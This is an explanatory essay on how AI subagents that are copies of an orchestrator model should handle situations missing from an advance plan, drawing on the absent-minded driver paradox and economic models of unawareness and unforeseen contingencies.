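# Unforeseen contingencies and the limits of advance plans for AI subagents

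## Plans, copies, and why an optimal plan leaves nothing to gain by deviating

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Larger tasks often go to several agents at once. One model instance, the orchestrator, divides the task and instructs other instances, the subagents, each of which carries out one part with its own limited context and reports back. The subagents often run on the same model as the orchestrator, so the orchestrator is writing instructions for copies of itself. Sooner or later a copy meets an unforeseen contingency, a situation that matters to the decision but was missing from the orchestrator's model of the task. The copy can take the action in its instructions anyway, or it can reoptimize, which means choosing again during execution. It is not obvious which better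 serves the plan's purpose, and the relevant research is spread across decision theory, the economics of contracts and experiments with artificial agents.

In decision theory, an executor gains nothing by departing from a plan if the planner's model included every situation that could arise and the plan was the best one available at the outset. Game theorists reached this result in the 1990s while debating a problem about a motorist who cannot tell one exit from the next, and their reasoning applies with little change to copies of a language model.

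### How an orchestrator delegates

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation in a way that fits many current systems. It describes an agent by four items: an instruction, which states the objective and what counts as success; a context, which holds the information selected for the job; a set of tools; and an underlying model. The orchestrator has only two actions: "Delegate" starts a subagent with these four items, and "Finish" ends the work with an answer. Subagents do everything else, such as editing files and opening web pages. Each subagent can use only the tools on its list and has only the instruction and context to work from. When it stops, it returns a short summary, any files it produced, and any error messages. The orchestrator adds these to its record and decides what to delegate next.

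Other designs fix more in advance. Some systems run subagents as isolated threads, mainly to keep the intermediate steps of a subtask out of the orchestrator's context, since a model's work tends to get worse as its context fills up. Others, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, rely on standing specialists with their own instructions and permissions. AOrchestra instead assembles each subagent when it is needed. Running on the model Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 80 per cent of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, at the first attempt, while the best rival framework in the comparison solved 66 per cent. The systems differ in many ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of any single feature, though Ruan and colleagues attribute part of it to careful selection of context.

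An orchestrator that passes on only what seems relevant to a subagent's part will usually leave out information that would show the subagent its place in the larger job, such as how many others ran before it, what they found, and why the orchestrator divided the work this way. The orchestrator can change course between delegations, but a subagent halfway through its part has only what it received at the start and what it has seen since. If the subagent runs on the same model as the orchestrator, it is a copy in the sense that matters here, with the same trained dispositions and objective but without the orchestrator's context.

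### What a plan is

Before any subagent starts, the orchestrator can decide what each one should do in each situation it expects. An ex ante plan is a rule, fixed before execution, that assigns an action to every situation the planner represented. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the standard formal version, in which a decision problem is a tree. At each branching point, either the agent moves or chance does, with fixed probabilities, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff. The agent does not always know which point it is at, so its decision points are grouped into information sets, each containing points that look the same to whoever has to act there. A plan is then a function x that gives, for each information set I, a probability distribution x(· | I) over the actions available there. In other words, a plan maps observations to actions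 and can randomize.

A planner therefore cannot assign different actions to two points in the same information set, because the executor could not tell which action to take. The function also covers points that the executor will never reach if it follows the plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) states this requirement explicitly. An ex ante plan is thus complete with respect to its tree, though the tree itself may be incomplete.

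Suppose an orchestrator has to convert a large archive of files to a new format, and it divides the files among subagents that are copies of its own model. Converting a file and deleting the original is worth 1. Converting it and keeping the original is worth 0.8, because the archive then takes up twice the space. Deleting an original that a live service still reads is worth −20, because the service breaks. The orchestrator's model of the task includes no such services, so it compares only 1 with 0.8, and its plan for every subagent is to convert each file and then delete the original.

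These values leave little room for error about the services. If services still read a fraction q of the old copies, and nobody could tell which, deletion would be worth (1 − q) − 20q = 1 − 21q on average. That falls below 0.8 once q exceeds 0.2/21, just under one file in a hundred. But a planner makes this calculation only if it has thought of the services.

### Many copies as one forgetful agent

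The subagent that converts the 400th file may see the same instruction and the same kind of file as the subagent that converted the third, with no trace of the others. If so, neither can tell which one it is. Game theorists have a model for this, although they built it for a single person with a poor memory.

In that model, an agent has perfect recall if, at every decision point, its observations let it reconstruct everything it has observed and done so far. Piccione and Rubinstein define this formally by listing, for each decision point, the information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took in them, in order. Recall is perfect if and only if any two points in the same information set have the same list. *Conditional Recall* (2025) breaks the condition into three parts: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and past, present and future have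 an unambiguous meaning for it. Piccione and Rubinstein named a breach of the third part absentmindedness. It occurs when two points on the same path lie in the same information set, so the agent cannot tell whether it has already been in its current situation.

Copies of a model fit this description if one counts them all as a single agent, because each copy has "forgotten" what the previous one learned and did. When an orchestrator calls copies one after another with identical contexts, the agent they form is also absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the idea of counting many actors as one agent to a 1957 paper by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many members have the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation's strategy is the set of instructions it gives its members. It has imperfect recall either because it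 has to keep those instructions simple or because its members cannot easily communicate, and both reasons apply to orchestrators.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply the same reading to software. Many instances of an agent "based on the same source code" may run at once in different places, and it can be useful to treat them as one agent whose parts have access to different information. Their later benchmark paper extends this to teams with a common objective, which behave mathematically like one "meta-player" with gaps in its memory. This requires only that the copies share their payoffs and that one plan covers them all, not that they share a mind.

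The device is hardly necessary in the file example, because the payoffs of separate files add up and each subagent's best choice does not depend on what the others do. Keeping the old file is worth 0.8 and deleting it is worth 1, so a copy that compares the two deletes it. The reasoning gets harder when the value of one copy's action depends on what another copy does in a situation that looks the same to both.

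### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein found a minimal example of that kind. A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Both decision points are therefore in one information set, so his plan can contain only one rule for both exits. The driver could be a model that the orchestrator calls once or twice with an identical context, where stopping is disastrous on the first call and ideal on the second.

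If the rule has to be a definite action, getting home is impossible. "Always exit" pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1. Randomizing does better. Let p be the probability of continuing at any exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, with probability p(1 − p), and he ends up at the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has a value of 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit would give 1.25.

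Now he reaches an exit. He has learned nothing that he did not expect, because he knew in the bar that he would come to one. But he can now ask where he is. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so among all his arrivals at an exit the first accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Write α for this probability of being at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver reconsider p on that basis. If he is at the first exit, a policy of continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. So he maximizes

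α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, the best choice is p = 1/3, which gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.8, while keeping to p = 2/3 would give him only 1.6. He seems to have a good reason to drop a plan that was optimal when he made it, although neither his information nor his tastes have changed.

A driver who continues only one time in three reaches the second exit less often, so on reaching an exit he should be more confident that it is the first one. This raises α to 3/4 and moves the best p again, to 1/2. The revisions settle only where his belief is consistent with his strategy, at α = 1/(1 + p). Putting that into the condition for the best p gives p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time-consistent if no different strategy for the remainder of the problem looks better at any information set that the agent reaches, and continuing with probability 4/9 is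 the driver's only time-consistent strategy. Evaluated from the bar, it is worth 32/27, about 1.19, while the original plan is worth 1.33, so a driver who reconsiders in this way at every exit does worse on average than one who keeps to the plan.

### The other exit held fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, found the example worthwhile but the analysis questionable. They argued that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Their objection is that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do at that exit, not what he does at the other. He knows that the same reasoning will occur to him there, and he should take this into account, but it gives him no control over the other exit.

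They therefore separate two standards. A plan is planning-optimal if it is best when the driver judges it as a whole before setting out. An action is action-optimal if it is best for whoever is acting at that moment, given what the other executors do. (For the driver, the other executor is himself at the other exit.) Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whichever it is, and that he is at the first one with probability 3/5. Exiting now pays 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second:

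(3/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 4) = 1.6.

If he continues at the first exit, he comes to the second, where he leaves with probability 1/3 and drives on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1:

(3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1) = 1.6.

Exiting and continuing are worth the same to the driver, so he loses nothing by randomizing between them in any proportions, including the plan's. He therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, and neither does his counterpart at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves report this calculation as the "modified multiself" approach, and credit Aumann and Roger Myerson with helping to shape it.

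The 4/9 comes from counting the second exit twice. The slope of the plan's value, 4 − 6p, has two parts. Continuing slightly more often at the first exit adds 4 − 3p per unit of probability. Continuing slightly more often at the second subtracts 3, and the driver gets there with probability p, so the second part is −3p. In Aumann and colleagues' analysis, the driver considers changing his behaviour only at his present exit, so he weighs exactly these two parts, which cancel at p = 2/3. In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, he changes his behaviour at both exits when he imagines himself at the first, and at the second again when he imagines himself there. The slope becomes 4 − 6p − 3p = 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9.

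The plan was worth 1.33 in the bar but is worth 1.6 at an exit, even though the driver was certain to reach one. Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove, who also replied to the original paper, pointed out that at an exit he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit the game, although he had thought it fair before he left. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) isolates the effect by removing the decision. A passenger rides in a car that leaves at each of two indistinguishable exits with probability 1/2. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4; at an exit, it is 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an exit. Because he can't tell the exits apart, a policy of buying a ticket at the first also means buying one at the second, where the odds are better. Unlike being at the start, arriving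 at an exit is evidence about location, and trips that reach both exits count twice among arrivals. The shift affects which bets to accept, but it gives the driver no reason to change his plan.

### The general result

Aumann and colleagues describe the driver's indifference at p = 2/3 as an instance of a general phenomenon, in which a planning-optimal decision is also action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a version of this for any finite decision problem with a single agent, with or without absentmindedness.

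Suppose that under an optimal plan, a copy acting alone at some information set could gain an average of d per visit by taking a different action. The planner could then have raised the probability of that action by a small amount ε for all copies that act in this information set. This would have raised the value of the whole plan by approximately ε times d times the expected number of visits to the information set. Two copies might deviate on the same run and interfere with each other, but the probability of that is of order ε², which is too small to cancel the gain when ε is small enough. A better plan was therefore available, so the original plan was not optimal. Tewolde and colleagues express the central step as an equation, in which the rate at which the plan's value changes with the probability of an action equals the expected number of visits times the value of that action to a copy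 that deviates alone.

The planner must be able to make the small shift, which under absentmindedness requires an executor that can randomize. Wei Dai (2009) describes the case without randomization in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. If the driver can only exit for certain or continue for certain, the best plan is to continue. But at an exit he then gives even odds to each location, so leaving appears to be worth 2 and continuing only 1. Continuing is therefore planning-optimal, but no choice is action-optimal. Aumann and colleagues considered this case uninteresting; Piccione and Rubinstein replied that access to random devices is far from obvious. The difficulty disappears when no path crosses the same information set twice, because at least one of the best plans then involves no randomization.

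A plan can leave nothing to gain by deviating and still not be optimal. For example, two subagents that have to agree on a date format may both use the clumsier one, and neither can improve the result by switching alone. Tewolde and colleagues give a small game in which no lone deviation improves on a plan worth 0, although the best plan is worth 5/4. So a copy's failure to find a profitable deviation is poor evidence that the plan is good, and a copy that does find one may have found a flaw in a plan that was never optimal. This matters in practice because finding an optimal plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time. When Tewolde and colleagues tried a leading commercial solver on their benchmark of 61 problems, it failed on all but tiny ones. They therefore designed their faster algorithms to look only for plans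 that no one-time deviation improves. An orchestrator that writes its plan as a few paragraphs of text has no better grounds for claiming that the plan is globally optimal.

### What a copy controls

In their survey of the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the paradox goes away if the driver is assumed to control only his present action. But they see no reason to treat that assumption as the only correct one. They ask why he should regard a change of mind now as a one-off event that tells him nothing about what he will do at the next exit, where he and his circumstances will be identical.

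Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, holds that one can and should model such problems so that no information set contains two points on one path. The driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to come first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. In their only symmetric equilibrium, both continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an expected payoff of 2, more than the forgetful driver can achieve. An orchestrator that can label its copies and give them different instructions should therefore do so, since part of the loss from imperfect recall comes from treating them alike. Halpern let the driver reconsider only at the first exit, which also leads back to 2/3. Barton Lipman described an approach in which the driver's current choice also governs any later exit, and the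 answer is then 4/9 again.

The dispute may have no resolution for people, and Piccione and Rubinstein thought the model lacks the detail needed to settle it. We can be more confident about two points for subagents. A copy that runs in its own process, with its own context, does not determine another copy's output, so the premise of Aumann and colleagues nearly describes how the system works. But copies with the same weights and near-identical contexts will tend to reason alike, so a copy that reasons its way to abandoning the plan has reason to expect that others are doing the same. The worry about correlated behaviour is therefore stronger for subagents than for the driver.

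The result survives that worry. Tewolde and colleagues compare two theories of what an agent should suppose when it considers a deviation. Causal decision theory has it suppose that only the present action changes. Evidential decision theory has it suppose that every copy in the same information set changes with it, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. Each theory needs a matching rule for beliefs about location. The causal theory goes with counting arrivals, as in the 3/5 above. The evidential theory goes with counting whole runs, weighted by how likely they are under the new policy. For the driver this second calculation gives 4p − 3p² once more, the very quantity he maximized in the bar. An optimal plan passes both tests. The trouble starts with a mixture, in which the agent counts arrivals and also supposes that its choice governs later ones. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded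 Driver*, had located the source of the paradox in the belief rule: it arises for "thirders", who count arrivals, and not for "halfers", who count runs. (The names come from a related puzzle about a sleeper who wakes once or twice and cannot remember whether she woke before.)

Communication complicates matters more than correlation does. Pierpaolo Battigalli, another respondent, argued that an executor cannot plan for a colleague to depart from instructions when the colleague will never learn that anything has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that an officer on a battlefield who sees the enemy may be unable to describe the position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. If a subagent can leave a note in a shared folder that later copies will read and obey, it controls more than its own action. The planner should then include the note in the tree as an available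 move, along with its effects on what later copies observe. The best plan then already covers when to leave one, and the general result still applies.

Even so, hardly anyone in the debate recommends that the driver act on his revised calculation. Piccione and Rubinstein write that commitment to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues used a separate standard for decisions on the road, when the driver could remember the planned policy, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out. A copy of the planner can follow that advice. If it has the same model of the task and asks which rule would have been best for all copies from the start, it will arrive at the plan it already has, or one of equal value.

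### What the result takes for granted

The proof uses three assumptions about the relation between planner and executor, which mostly appear in the literature as part of the definitions, without further discussion.

The planner and whoever carries out the plan must have the same payoffs. In the tree, payoffs are attached to the ends of paths and do not change along the way, so the driver at the exit wants what he wanted in the bar. Isbell's organisation works because its members have the same interests. Copies of one model plausibly do too, to the extent that the orchestrator supplies the objective and the copy adopts it. Identical weights alone do not guarantee this, since a subagent that pursues only the success criteria for its own part may rank outcomes differently from an orchestrator that is responsible for the whole task.

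Each decision point must belong to exactly one information set. The driver satisfies this condition because he cannot tell the two exits apart at either one. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who does not satisfy it. He recognizes the first exit when he is there, but at the second he thinks he could be at either, so his information sets overlap. A subagent can be in that state if its log is complete early in a job and truncated later. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal strategy is no longer action-optimal.

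The planner and executor must also share one complete decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues note in a parenthesis that the player may be unable to tell points apart but is "always aware of the full game structure". The driver does not know which exit he is at, but he knows that there are two, where each leads and what each outcome is worth. Whether he is in the bar or on the road, he compares following the plan with deviating from it over the same branches. In the file example, the planner's tree has a branch for deleting the old copy and a branch for keeping it, but none where a live service is still reading the file. If a subagent finds such a service, the plan assigns no action at that point.

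## What makes a contingency unforeseen

A contingency is unforeseen only if the orchestrator's model of the task lacked it altogether. Suppose that a subagent in the file example finds that a live service still reads the original it is about to delete. An orchestrator that had considered this possibility could have sent the same instruction. It might have accepted the risk, concluded that no such service existed, had no idea how common such services were, or known exactly what to do about them and left that out to keep the instruction short. The orchestrator foresaw the contingency in all of these cases.

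### Contingencies that the planner did foresee

An orchestrator may know that live services could read the old copies but consider it unlikely. Suppose it believes that they read one old copy in a thousand, and that the subagents cannot tell which. Deletion is then worth 1 − 21 × 0.001 = 0.979 per file on average, compared with 0.8 for keeping, so the orchestrator orders deletion although it expects to break a service now and then. Its plan took outages into account, so an outage would be bad luck rather than an unforeseen contingency. If the subagents could tell which files were in use, this orchestrator's tree would have a branch for that observation, and its plan could assign an action there.

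Another orchestrator gives probability zero to the possibility that a service is reading the files, perhaps because an administrator has confirmed that every service now uses new storage. It still represents that possibility, and its plan can include an action for it. In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) distinguish this case from an unforeseen one by the effect of an "uninformative" statement, such as "a service might or might not be reading the files." An orchestrator that has already ruled this out learns nothing from the statement and has no reason to change its plan, but one that had never thought of it may change its plan because of the statement alone.

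They also use contracts to argue that "unforeseen" means more than "given probability zero". One advantage of short-term contracts is that people can anticipate the near future more easily than the distant future. If the parties merely gave distant contingencies probability zero, they would see no harm in leaving them out of a long contract, and so would not see this advantage in a short one.

An orchestrator may also know that services read some of the old copies, but not how many. If the share could be anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in twenty, deletion is worth 0.998 at one end and −0.05 at the other, and the orchestrator cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on. Economists call this ambiguity. In his survey *Unawareness* (2014), Schipper distinguishes it from risk, where the decision maker can assign a probability to every relevant contingency, and from unawareness, where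 the decision maker has not thought of them all. The boundary between ambiguity and unawareness is open to dispute. *Ambiguity and awareness* argues that information is often ambiguous in the ordinary sense of having several interpretations, and that concepts from the study of unawareness can model this. An orchestrator might be unable to narrow down the share of files in use because it has not thought of some fact that would settle it, such as whether the archive once fed a public website.

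Finally, the orchestrator may know what it wants done and not write it down. A rule to keep any file that turns out to be in use improves the outcome by 20.8, from −20 to 0.8, whenever it applies. If it applies to one file in a thousand, the average gain is about 0.021 per file. An orchestrator that expects checking each file to reduce the outcome by more than that does better to leave the rule out. If a subagent then comes across a live service, its instruction does not cover the case, even though the orchestrator knew the answer before execution began. Dekel and colleagues believe that people who write contracts could usually include the contingencies they failed to foresee if they took enough time, but do not get around to it. The resulting document may look the same as one shortened on purpose, but a planner can judge whether a rule is worth including only if it has thought of the contingency.

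Not everything that a planner fails to foresee matters. Dekel and colleagues give the example of choosing a route to work, where hardly anyone thinks of every construction site or ambulance that could cause a delay. This makes no difference to someone who has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Similarly, an orchestrator might know from earlier archives that deletion has been worth 0.97 per file on average. Its choice between deleting everything and keeping everything is then sound even if it doesn't know why some deletions went wrong. But the average is of little use to a subagent looking at a file that belongs to a live service, because deleting that file is worth −20. An omission that is harmless when choosing a blanket rule can therefore matter a great deal to an executor that sees more than the planner did.

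### Why an ordinary state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a state space Ω, a set of complete and mutually exclusive descriptions of how the world might be, called states. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "a live service reads this file" is the set of states in which a live service reads it. Let K(E) be the set of states in which an agent knows that E has occurred, U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬E the set of states outside E.

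In the standard version of this model, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. This property, called negative introspection, is reasonable for ordinary ignorance but not for unawareness. The contract theorist Hart planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations would rule out the driveway he wanted. He did not know they would, and it would be absurd to claim that he knew he did not know.

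Some economists therefore tried to model unawareness by dropping negative introspection and keeping the other assumptions about knowledge. In an example by John Geanakoplos, a scientist runs a routine experiment without ever having thought that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. If it is, a strange result leads her to discover this. Otherwise, she gets the expected result, learns nothing, and still regards both states as possible. In that case, she does not know that the ozone layer is disintegrating, and she does not know that she does not know. Dekel and colleagues find this puzzling because in the model she considers a state possible without recognizing what happens in it.

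Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, show that the trouble is general. Their result uses four conditions:

- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that it is unaware of the particular event E, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
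- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- *Necessitation*: an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose that in some state an agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of the event U(E), its own unawareness. Plausibility holds for that event as for any other, so the agent does not know that it does not know U(E). But by KU introspection the agent never knows U(E), which makes "the agent does not know U(E)" true in every state. The agent therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, and necessitation does not allow this. So there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything:

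U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Replacing necessitation with monotonicity, another common condition, does not help much. Monotonicity means that if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues construct a small model without either condition, in which an agent is unaware of some events and still knows others. But their model violates weak necessitation, a milder requirement that they find hard to give up. Under weak necessitation, an agent that is aware of a possibility should at least know trivial truths about it, such as that the possibility implies itself. Once they add this requirement, an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

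The file example shows where a standard model goes wrong. "A live service reads this file or none does" and "this file is large or it is not" are both true in every state, so in a standard model they are the same event, and an agent that knows one knows the other. The orchestrator surely knows the statement about size, so in the model it also knows the statement about services, which it has never thought of. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions together: every proposition is either true or false in every state, and an agent's knowledge of a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. The states in such a model have to be both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world, but if the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's.

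Not everyone accepts that the result rules out standard models. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces may fail for one of them but can model the other two simply. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the problem to necessitation, which an agent with real gaps in its awareness violates anyway, and proposes a revised version. The result about weak necessitation limits such repairs, because anyone who keeps a standard state space and the three conditions on unawareness has to accept that an agent can be aware of a possibility and still not know a trivial truth about it.

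### Many state spaces instead of one

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the result by replacing the single state space with a family of spaces, ranked by how much their states can describe. For example, two facts about a file might be whether its conversion succeeded and whether a live service reads the original. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. Below it are two spaces with two states each, one describing only the conversion and the other only the service, and neither ranks above the other. At the bottom is a space whose single state describes neither fact. Projections connect the spaces by erasing detail, so "converted, service reading" becomes "converted" in the space about conversion.

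The event that a service reads the file consists of every state, in any space, whose description includes that fact as true, and its negation consists of every state whose description includes it as false. The two states that describe only the conversion belong to neither. At each state, the possibilities that an agent considers all lie in one space, which may be less expressive than the space that contains the state itself. If that space cannot express an event, the agent is unaware of the event. For example, when the file has been converted and a service is reading the original, the orchestrator considers only "converted" and "not converted", so it is unaware of the event that a service reads the file.

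The argument of Dekel and colleagues now fails at the step from KU introspection to Ω. The agent still never knows that it is unaware of the service, but "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the service" is now true only in the six states that can express the question of a service, rather than in all nine states of the family. The agent's unawareness consists of failing to know this narrower statement. Necessitation and the conditions on unawareness still hold for the family as a whole. An agent is also unaware of an event exactly when it is unaware of the event's negation, so Heifetz and colleagues describe their model as one of awareness of questions and issues rather than of single events.

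A family of spaces can also represent what one agent believes about another's awareness. Schipper's survey gives the example of the sale of a firm. The owner knows that there may be a lawsuit and that the buyer hasn't thought of it, while the buyer knows that there may be a valuable innovation and that the owner hasn't thought of it. Each represents the other's view with a poorer space than its own, one that leaves out what the other hasn't thought of. A subagent that has found the live service can likewise represent an orchestrator that never considered the question. The orchestrator could not have represented its own gap this way, because it would have needed the richer space.

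### What choices reveal

Someone who has never thought of a lawsuit often makes the same choices as someone who is sure there will be none. Salvatore Modica, Aldo Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon built on this idea with a model in which the agent tacitly assumes a default answer to any question it does not ask. In some settings, their agent behaves just like one that gives the unforeseen states probability zero. Li's account of choice under unawareness includes a similar case. A single decision to delete the old files therefore does not reveal whether the orchestrator had ruled out live services or never thought of them.

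Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, distinguishes being unaware of an event from giving it probability zero by also looking at choices that depend on the event's negation. He calls an event null if changing what the decision maker would receive in that event never affects their choice. If the decision maker gives an event probability zero, the event is null, but its negation has probability one and is not null. If the decision maker is unaware of the event, both are null.

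His example is the purchase of a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under one contract the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit, and under another the seller does. Under a third, the seller bears the cost, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit doesn't care who would bear its cost but objects to the extra payment. A buyer who is sure there will be one doesn't mind the extra payment but cares who bears the cost. Only a buyer who has missed both clauses is indifferent among all three contracts. No assignment of probabilities can produce this pattern, because the probabilities of a lawsuit and of no lawsuit must add up to one. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, extends the result to models whose states also describe what the decision maker knows, and shows that the definitions in terms of choice and knowledge agree.

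An analyst can still reproduce the buyer's choices with probabilities by pooling the states from every state space and assigning zero probability to those the buyer does not reason about. Schipper objects that these can't be the buyer's own probabilities. She would have to be thinking about the lawsuit to explain that she gave it probability zero because she was unaware of it.

The test may also destroy the unawareness it is meant to measure, because a buyer who reads the third contract carefully will learn from it that a lawsuit is possible. Schipper finds that an observer can then learn very little. If someone reverses a preference between two options after considering a third, the observer can conclude that the person's awareness has grown, but not what they have become aware of. An experimenter who asks a language model to choose between plans that differ only in how they treat live services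 faces the same problem, because the question puts live services into the model's context.

Kochov (2009), in *A Model of Limited Foresight*, offers a different way to identify unforeseen events, using choices whose consequences unfold over time. He compares two actions, L and R, whose payments depend on a series of events like coin tosses. R pays $10 if the first toss is heads, or $10 at a later date if it is tails. L's payments depend on more distant tosses but also total $10 whatever happens. Kochov calls such actions effectively certain. A person who foresees every toss and cares only about the total should value both at $10. If she values R at $10 and L at less, she has not seen that the distant payments offset each other. Uncertainty about the odds can't explain the difference, since L pays the same total under any odds. Kochov therefore treats an event as foreseen if the person values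 every effectively certain action that depends on it at its fixed total. This test separates unforeseen events from ambiguous ones, which is impossible in his framework when all uncertainty resolves at once.

Her valuation of L also changes over time. After the first toss, she understands the rest and values L at $10, whether it landed heads or tails. With complete foresight, she would have anticipated this and valued L at $10 from the start. In Kochov's model, she revises her plans only when something unanticipated changes how she understands the situation.

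Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, assumes that people are aware of their unawareness, so unforeseen events are never null in his model. The person who discounts L suspects that her picture is incomplete, while Schipper's buyer has no such suspicion and would pay nothing for protection against a problem that has not occurred to her. An orchestrator could resemble either. Kochov's test is harder to interpret for an agent that makes calculation errors, as language models do, because a failure to see that distant payments cancel may reflect an arithmetic error rather than a missing possibility.

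### What a language model had in mind

Economists define unawareness in different ways. Schipper describes it as an inability to conceive of an event. Dekel and colleagues also count an agent as unaware if it could have thought of the event but did not do so when choosing. Both definitions cover a doctor decades before AIDS appeared, who neither foresaw the disease nor could have described it, but they differ on most of what a language model overlooks. A model trained on a large share of the world's technical writing can explain, if asked, that live services sometimes read files from old archives. Under Schipper's definition, the orchestrator in the file example would therefore have been aware of such services all along. Yet it left the −20 out of its comparison, so its plan could not reflect it.

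For an orchestrator, we have to distinguish what the model could recall, what it considered while planning, and what it wrote in the instruction. A contingency is unforeseen if the model could recall it but did not consider it, and only unwritten if the model considered it but did not write it down. The subagent usually sees only the instruction, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

Logicians draw a related distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge. Schipper's survey describes a model by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern in which an agent knows something explicitly if it knows it implicitly and is also aware of it. Schipper doubts that implicit knowledge means much by itself, and compares it to Newton announcing that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. The notion is less strange for a language model, because a user can often bring out its implicit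 knowledge with a question. Schipper also warns that implicit knowledge may differ from what an agent would know once it became aware, because the agent's information may change at the same time. Questioning a model can change its information in this way. Asking whether anything still reads the old files suggests that something might, so the answer does not show what the model would have thought of unprompted.

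There is some evidence that a model can represent a fact without using it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) starts from a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most of the leading models that people tried recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The paper treats this as a failure of routing rather than of knowledge. It proposes to test, among other things, whether a simple classifier can read from the model's internal activations that the constraint applies, and whether that information reaches the decision. For a plan, considering a possibility has to mean that it could have affected the choice of action. So if the paper's diagnosis is right, a trace of live services in the orchestrator's activations would not show that the orchestrator had considered them.

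A good choice doesn't prove awareness either. The same paper points out that a model can get such questions right by inferring the hidden constraint, or by preferring the conservative option for unrelated reasons. For example, a subagent that never deletes anything won't break a live service by deleting its files, whether or not it considered that such a service might exist.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that a good account of awareness growth has to address the attitudes people already have towards propositions they are unaware of. An orchestrator that has never considered live services may still be disposed to protect them as soon as they come up. A subagent that runs on the same model probably shares that disposition, so its reaction to a live service is some evidence of what the orchestrator would have wanted, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator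 had considered the matter.

### Hard cases

A contingency is unforeseen when the planner failed to foresee it as a possibility. Dekel and colleagues reserve "unaware" for this failure and exclude possibilities that an agent knows of but does not understand. If the orchestrator sees a process called "archive-sync" in a list and has no idea what it does, the process is not an unforeseen contingency. The orchestrator knows that it lacks information, and it could have asked about the process or planned for the worst.

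An instruction sometimes covers a case that the planner never considered. Many orchestrators work from templates, and a template might include the line "do not delete files that are in use". The orchestrator may copy the line without considering it when deciding whether to delete or keep files. The subagent then has an instruction that covers the files the live service is using. Whoever wrote the template probably foresaw the problem, but the orchestrator did not, and it may have divided the work in a way that makes the line impossible to follow, for example by giving the subagents no way to check which files are in use.

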